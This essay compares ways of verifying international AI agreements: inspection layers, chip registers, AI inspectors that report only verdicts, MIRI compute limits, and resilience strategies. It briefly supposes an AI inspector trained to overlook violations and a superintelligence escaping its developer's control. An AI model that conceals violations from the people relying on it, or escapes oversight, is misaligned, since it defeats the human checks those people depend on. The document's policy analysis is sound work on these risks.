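*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of RAND and colleagues, divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer's chips did the declared work and that this work obeyed the rules. They must also check that known data centres are not doing undeclared work and that no hidden clusters exist elsewhere.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors would catch undeclared work in a known data centre 95% of the time but find a hidden cluster only 30% of the time. The chance of catching a determined cheat is then about 30%, and better monitoring of the known data centre would not raise it.

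Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they leave open what the rules should be. The choice of rules matters for MAIM because inspectors cannot measure "no intelligence recursion". States would have to turn it into a rule about models, data and code, such as a limit on the compute that may run research agents without human review.

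### Which methods work today

The paper describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, which it calls layers. Those that rely on people could start soon, while the technical ones need much more development.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially to inspectors | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
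| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications | Already in use; effectiveness unclear |
| Security features in chips | Each chip signs a record of its work | Partly built into current chips, but probably hackable |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Inspectors check that declared work explains the chips' power use | Sensors and methods of analysis unfinished |

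Frontier projects have involved many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small, vetted group, and automation would make this easier. An intelligence recursion, in which AI takes over the research, would leave fewer human witnesses just when inspectors most needed them. Baker and colleagues mention that developers could train AI engineers to report violations, but a developer that wanted to cheat could remove that training.

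Chips that record their own work would give inspectors the most detail, but the companies that design them have a mixed record on security. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. If inspectors could not trust the chips already in use, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices are easier to secure because engineers can keep them simple and add them to existing data centres. Inspectors could also ask a developer to save snapshots of a training run, then repeat randomly chosen stretches on computers they trust. If a fraction f of the stretches is false and inspectors repeat n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

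1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of the stretches were false, 60 checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. This assumes that a false stretch always fails the check, but a skilled cheat might be able to fake one that passes.

Inspectors could not tell from repeating the declared work whether the chips also did something else. To check for that, they would compare the declared work with the chips' total power use, which gives only an approximate answer. If their estimate could be wrong by 5%, a site with a million H100-equivalents could hide the work of 50,000 of them.

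A chip register is a way to find hidden clusters. Inspectors would check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips at every stage from factory to destruction, perhaps using cameras and identification marks that are hard to fake. This needs organisation more than new technology. The difficulty is registering the millions of chips already sold.

### AI inspectors that report only a verdict

Human inspectors remember what they see, so a developer has good reason to keep them away from its models and code. An AI inspector could examine everything, report only whether the developer had complied, and then have its memory wiped. Both governments would first examine the inspector and the computers it ran on. One side would control what information left the building, while the other made sure nobody tampered with the machines.

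A yes-or-no verdict contains one bit of information. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, come to about 5.4 trillion bits, so nobody could smuggle the model out through even a million verdicts. But an idea for a better training method might take only a few thousand bits, so the developer would also want to limit the number of questions.

Parts of this system exist. Nvidia and other chip designers offer Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it for confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. But those parties were cooperating, and a hostile state would try much harder to break the protection.

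In 2025 Baker and colleagues thought it was unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough to serve as inspectors. Trust is now probably a bigger obstacle than the agents' ability to examine code. Each government would need to know that the other had not trained the inspector to overlook certain violations.

A bare verdict would also be an awkward basis for sabotage, since the accusing government could not see the evidence and the accused would deny the charge. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with milder responses, such as a request for clarification, a closer inspection or a temporary pause at the suspect cluster. An inspector might also be allowed to name the declaration that looked wrong, though this would reveal a little more.

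### Whether threats can win access

All of these methods except espionage need the inspected state's consent. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of sabotage will help obtain that consent. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis calls this circular, because the threatening state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

One way out, according to Abecassis, is for the state to threaten targets it can already find, including ones unrelated to AI, unless the rival allows inspections. He thinks this would be unprecedented and that states would resist such blackmail. Iraq is a near precedent. It readmitted UN inspectors under threat of invasion, and the United States could tell that Iraq was keeping inspectors out without knowing what weapons it had. But Iraq was far weaker than the United States, and it was invaded anyway, so other governments may conclude that letting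 inspectors in offers little protection.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can begin with what each state can do alone and "mature into a system of international verification". Espionage would make a secret race risky enough that both sides would prefer to let each other see some of their work. They could then agree to verify the locations of chips and let AI help inspect data centres. Better evidence would make the threat of sabotage more credible and allow states to enforce stricter agreements. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt governments would hurry to adopt verification without this pressure.

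This answers the objection that the argument is circular if espionage is good enough at the start. In the earlier example, where sabotage works 90% of the time, the threat of sabotage deters a developer that would lose as much from sabotage as it would gain from success, provided the chance of detection is above 56%. Spies with a 60% chance of detecting a project could therefore start the process. If inspections then raised that chance to 80%, the threat would deter even a developer that stood to gain two and a half times as much as it could lose.

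If spies achieve only 30%, the first threat would be too weak to win anything. The reply is therefore more convincing for China, which can watch relatively open American laboratories, than for the United States. It also assumes that the threat doesn't drive projects into hiding before the inspections begin.

### When inspections help an attacker

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that they disagreed because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections would also create opportunities for spying. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

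Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this tension is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state promises not to arm and another watches it. Suppose at first that there are no inspectors. In each round, cheating costs k and produces a weapon with probability λ, while the other side's own intelligence detects the attempt with probability τ. Let S be the two states' combined gain from the agreement, and g what the cheat would gain from the weapon. Ignoring the discount on future payoffs, the agreement can hold only if

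[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λg − k.

The left side is the largest reward the cheat could lose, multiplied by the chance that the other state finds out, either during the work or once the weapon exists. With λ = 0.1, k = 2, S = 10 and g = 100, τ must be at least 0.78. If g rises to 150, even perfect detection is not enough. A state that expects AI to give it permanent dominance could be in that position. Daley similarly argues that a leader with a potentially decisive advantage has no incentive to accept monitoring.

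Inspectors raise τ, but they may also learn how to attack the sites they visit. If they learn too much, their government may gain more from breaking the agreement than from keeping it. An agreement is possible only if some level of access reveals enough about compliance without revealing too much about weaknesses, and such a level may not exist.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several historical cases. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses, and France would not accept general arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period limited the construction of large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could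 monitor on its own.

This history partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja, since rivals began with what they could see for themselves. But the purpose of an AI project is much harder to see than a battleship. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are so similar and so closely connected that checking one exposes the other. They think inspecting general AI models would probably require states to disclose algorithms and training data.

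Under MAIM, a register of AI sites poses a more direct danger because it is also a list of targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But both countries also had missile submarines that could survive an attack on those bases. States are supposed to keep their AI projects vulnerable under MAIM, so a government that handed over its list would be relying heavily on its rivals' restraint.

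An inspector that reports only its verdict might let states reveal less. Daley argues that monitoring systems should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and should let the inspected state confirm what left the site. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a complete system could withstand a hostile state. Better AI can also extract more information from the same records. A rival might use a series of reports on total chip use, for example, to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments.

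### Drawing the line at chips and data centres

Abecassis would move the red line back to advanced chip production or the concentration of compute in data centres, which happen much earlier than automated research and are easier for rivals to see. Moving the line back lengthens the time between crossing it and reaching superintelligence (T in the earlier condition for timely sabotage), so even slow intelligence services might be able to respond.

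With an earlier line, analysts also don't have to judge what a large cluster is for. But a state could be sure that its rival had crossed the line and still attack a harmless project. The line would also prohibit much of what AI companies already do, so governments would have to scale back an existing industry before they could enforce it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the development of more capable general AI, potentially for decades.

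| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training runs above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training runs below 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Prohibited |

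Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% use, they would take 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore keep its chips without being able to train a prohibited model in a reasonable time.

The limits are far below current practice. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a developer could not legally repeat that run. The ceiling is also a hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations that Kaplan gave as an upper bound for most of the Claude models released in 2026. People could keep using existing models, and developers could build specialised systems such as those for self-driving cars. But the world would give up better general-purpose AI and any medical or scientific advances that depended on it.

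The draft treaty's supporters accept other drawbacks too. The United States would lose its lead, investors would suffer, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. The MIRI researchers believe that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these sacrifices. Someone who thinks the risk is much smaller could reasonably refuse to make them.

The proposal includes a ban on research because better algorithms would gradually make the limits on compute ineffective. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today will need only 10²² in just over four years. If it falls sixfold a year, this will take about two and a half years. The proposal would use interviews and whistleblowers to help enforce the ban, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary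 skills. These methods will work less well as AI agents become able to do the research themselves.

### Chips hidden before an agreement begins

A state could sign the agreement while keeping a secret stock of chips. The MIRI proposal therefore treats voluntary registration as insufficient and calls for intelligence services and domestic police to search for hidden chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, power data, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. Inspectors would initially need continuing physical access to the chips they found, because current technology cannot reliably verify how a chip is being used if its location is unknown.

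Even a fairly small failure would matter. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40% utilization, could perform the prohibited 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours and 10²⁶ in 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimated that the largest hidden cluster could be up to ten times that size.

The MIRI researchers reject the argument that new chips will soon make the old ones unimportant, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. In 2025 they thought that large secret state-run facilities probably didn't exist yet, but that governments might build them as they came to understand the stakes. Each year without a chip register makes the eventual search for unmonitored chips harder.

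If the search failed, governments would again have to decide how to act on uncertain evidence. Under the proposal, they would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could later disrupt the forbidden project. According to the proposal, leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Removing existing chips and factories would give more protection, since a cheater might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but it would also take away the AI services that the agreement is meant to preserve.

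### Making a rival's breakthrough survivable

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy they call AGI Rideout. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. It would not try to restrict AI progress, and would put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when each side could survive a first strike well enough to retaliate.

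Mazarr proposes a related plan called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind, and make its society more resilient, including by protecting infrastructure, improving cybersecurity and preparing to operate with damaged systems. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also argues for making resilience a core part of national AI strategy.

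These measures reduce L, the loss that a state expects if a rival succeeds, and so raise the threshold for a strike. In the earlier example, where an attack costs 10 and works half the time, reducing L from 1,000 to below 344 would stop the poorly informed state from attacking when its search found nothing. L would have to fall to about 56 for the state to ignore an alarm as well. Resilience could therefore prevent the least justified attacks fairly easily, but would have to be very effective to make a government ignore a specific warning.

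There are good reasons to think a state might survive a rival's breakthrough. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which might be costly or sometimes impossible. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon describes ways to keep a nuclear deterrent working even if AI made submarines easy to find at sea. One is to put missile submarines in large inland lakes, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters.

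### If a single lead is decisive

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach different fields at different times, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think an intelligence recursion could make a single lead decisive. A superintelligence that escaped its developer's control could also overwhelm a country that had prepared only for ordinary attacks.

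The disagreement is partly about probability. Suppose resilience limits the loss to 50 if a rival's lead is temporary, but the loss is still 1,000 if the lead is decisive. With d as the chance of a decisive lead, the expected loss is

L = 1,000d + 50(1 − d).

The poorly informed state will hold back after a fruitless search only if L stays below about 344, which requires d to be under 31%. Resilience can therefore be useful even when leaders take the danger of a decisive lead seriously, but it would not restrain leaders who thought such a lead more likely than not.

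Recent evidence makes Mazarr's assumption less safe. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and a faster race leaves less time to build defences. One lead may still not be decisive, because factories, armies and power grids may change slowly. Participants in RAND's Two Moonshots game, described by Predd and colleagues, wanted the American government to be able to judge quickly whether a rival's AGI would give the rival a lasting advantage, but no test for this exists.

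Some resilience measures would also make AI projects harder to observe. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI industry, while asking intelligence services to learn as much as possible about China's. If China also hid and dispersed parts of its industry, each country would find it harder to follow the other's progress. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller warns that a state cannot maximise both its protection against attack and the vulnerability that might reassure its rivals.

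Some of this conflict is avoidable. A state could disperse its data centres and still declare where they are, or build spare capacity without hiding it. Its projects would then be visible but difficult to destroy. That would suit a verification agreement, but not MAIM, which depends on projects being both visible and vulnerable.

### Comparing the three approaches

| | Agreed verification | Earlier red lines | Resilience and restraint |
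|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low for interviews and whistleblowers; potentially over $100 billion if states must replace insecure chips | Very high, because most frontier AI development stops | High upfront spending and some loss of efficiency |
| Time needed | Short for methods that rely on people; much longer for technical ones | Long, because states must agree, find existing chips and restrict research | Can start at once, but broad protection takes years |
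| Political feasibility | Moderate for limited monitoring, poor for intrusive inspections | Very poor at present | Best, because a state can do most of it alone |
| Against a determined concealer | Good for new chips if a register works; weak for old hidden chips | More warning of new construction; still weak for old hidden chips | Does not find the project, but may limit the harm if one lead is not decisive |

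These ratings are rough judgements, and politics could change them faster than technology does. The MIRI proposal itself says that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. The idea also has opponents, including Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Resilience is easier to start, but Mueller expects private companies to resist paying for it if they see no need.

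Governments and donors have spent little on verification research so far, and a lack of available money has not been the main limit. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the leading technical proposals, and expect another $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. Even the top of that range is a tiny fraction of the cost of replacing insecure chips. States could afford to develop several methods at once and have skilled attackers test them before anyone had to rely on them.

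Verification methods take time to develop, and money can't easily shorten that time. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the nuclear test ban. For AI, he proposes short cycles of joint testing, which could begin before governments agree on any limits. A chip register is especially urgent because new chips can be tracked from the factory, while every chip left unregistered is one more that inspectors would later have to find.
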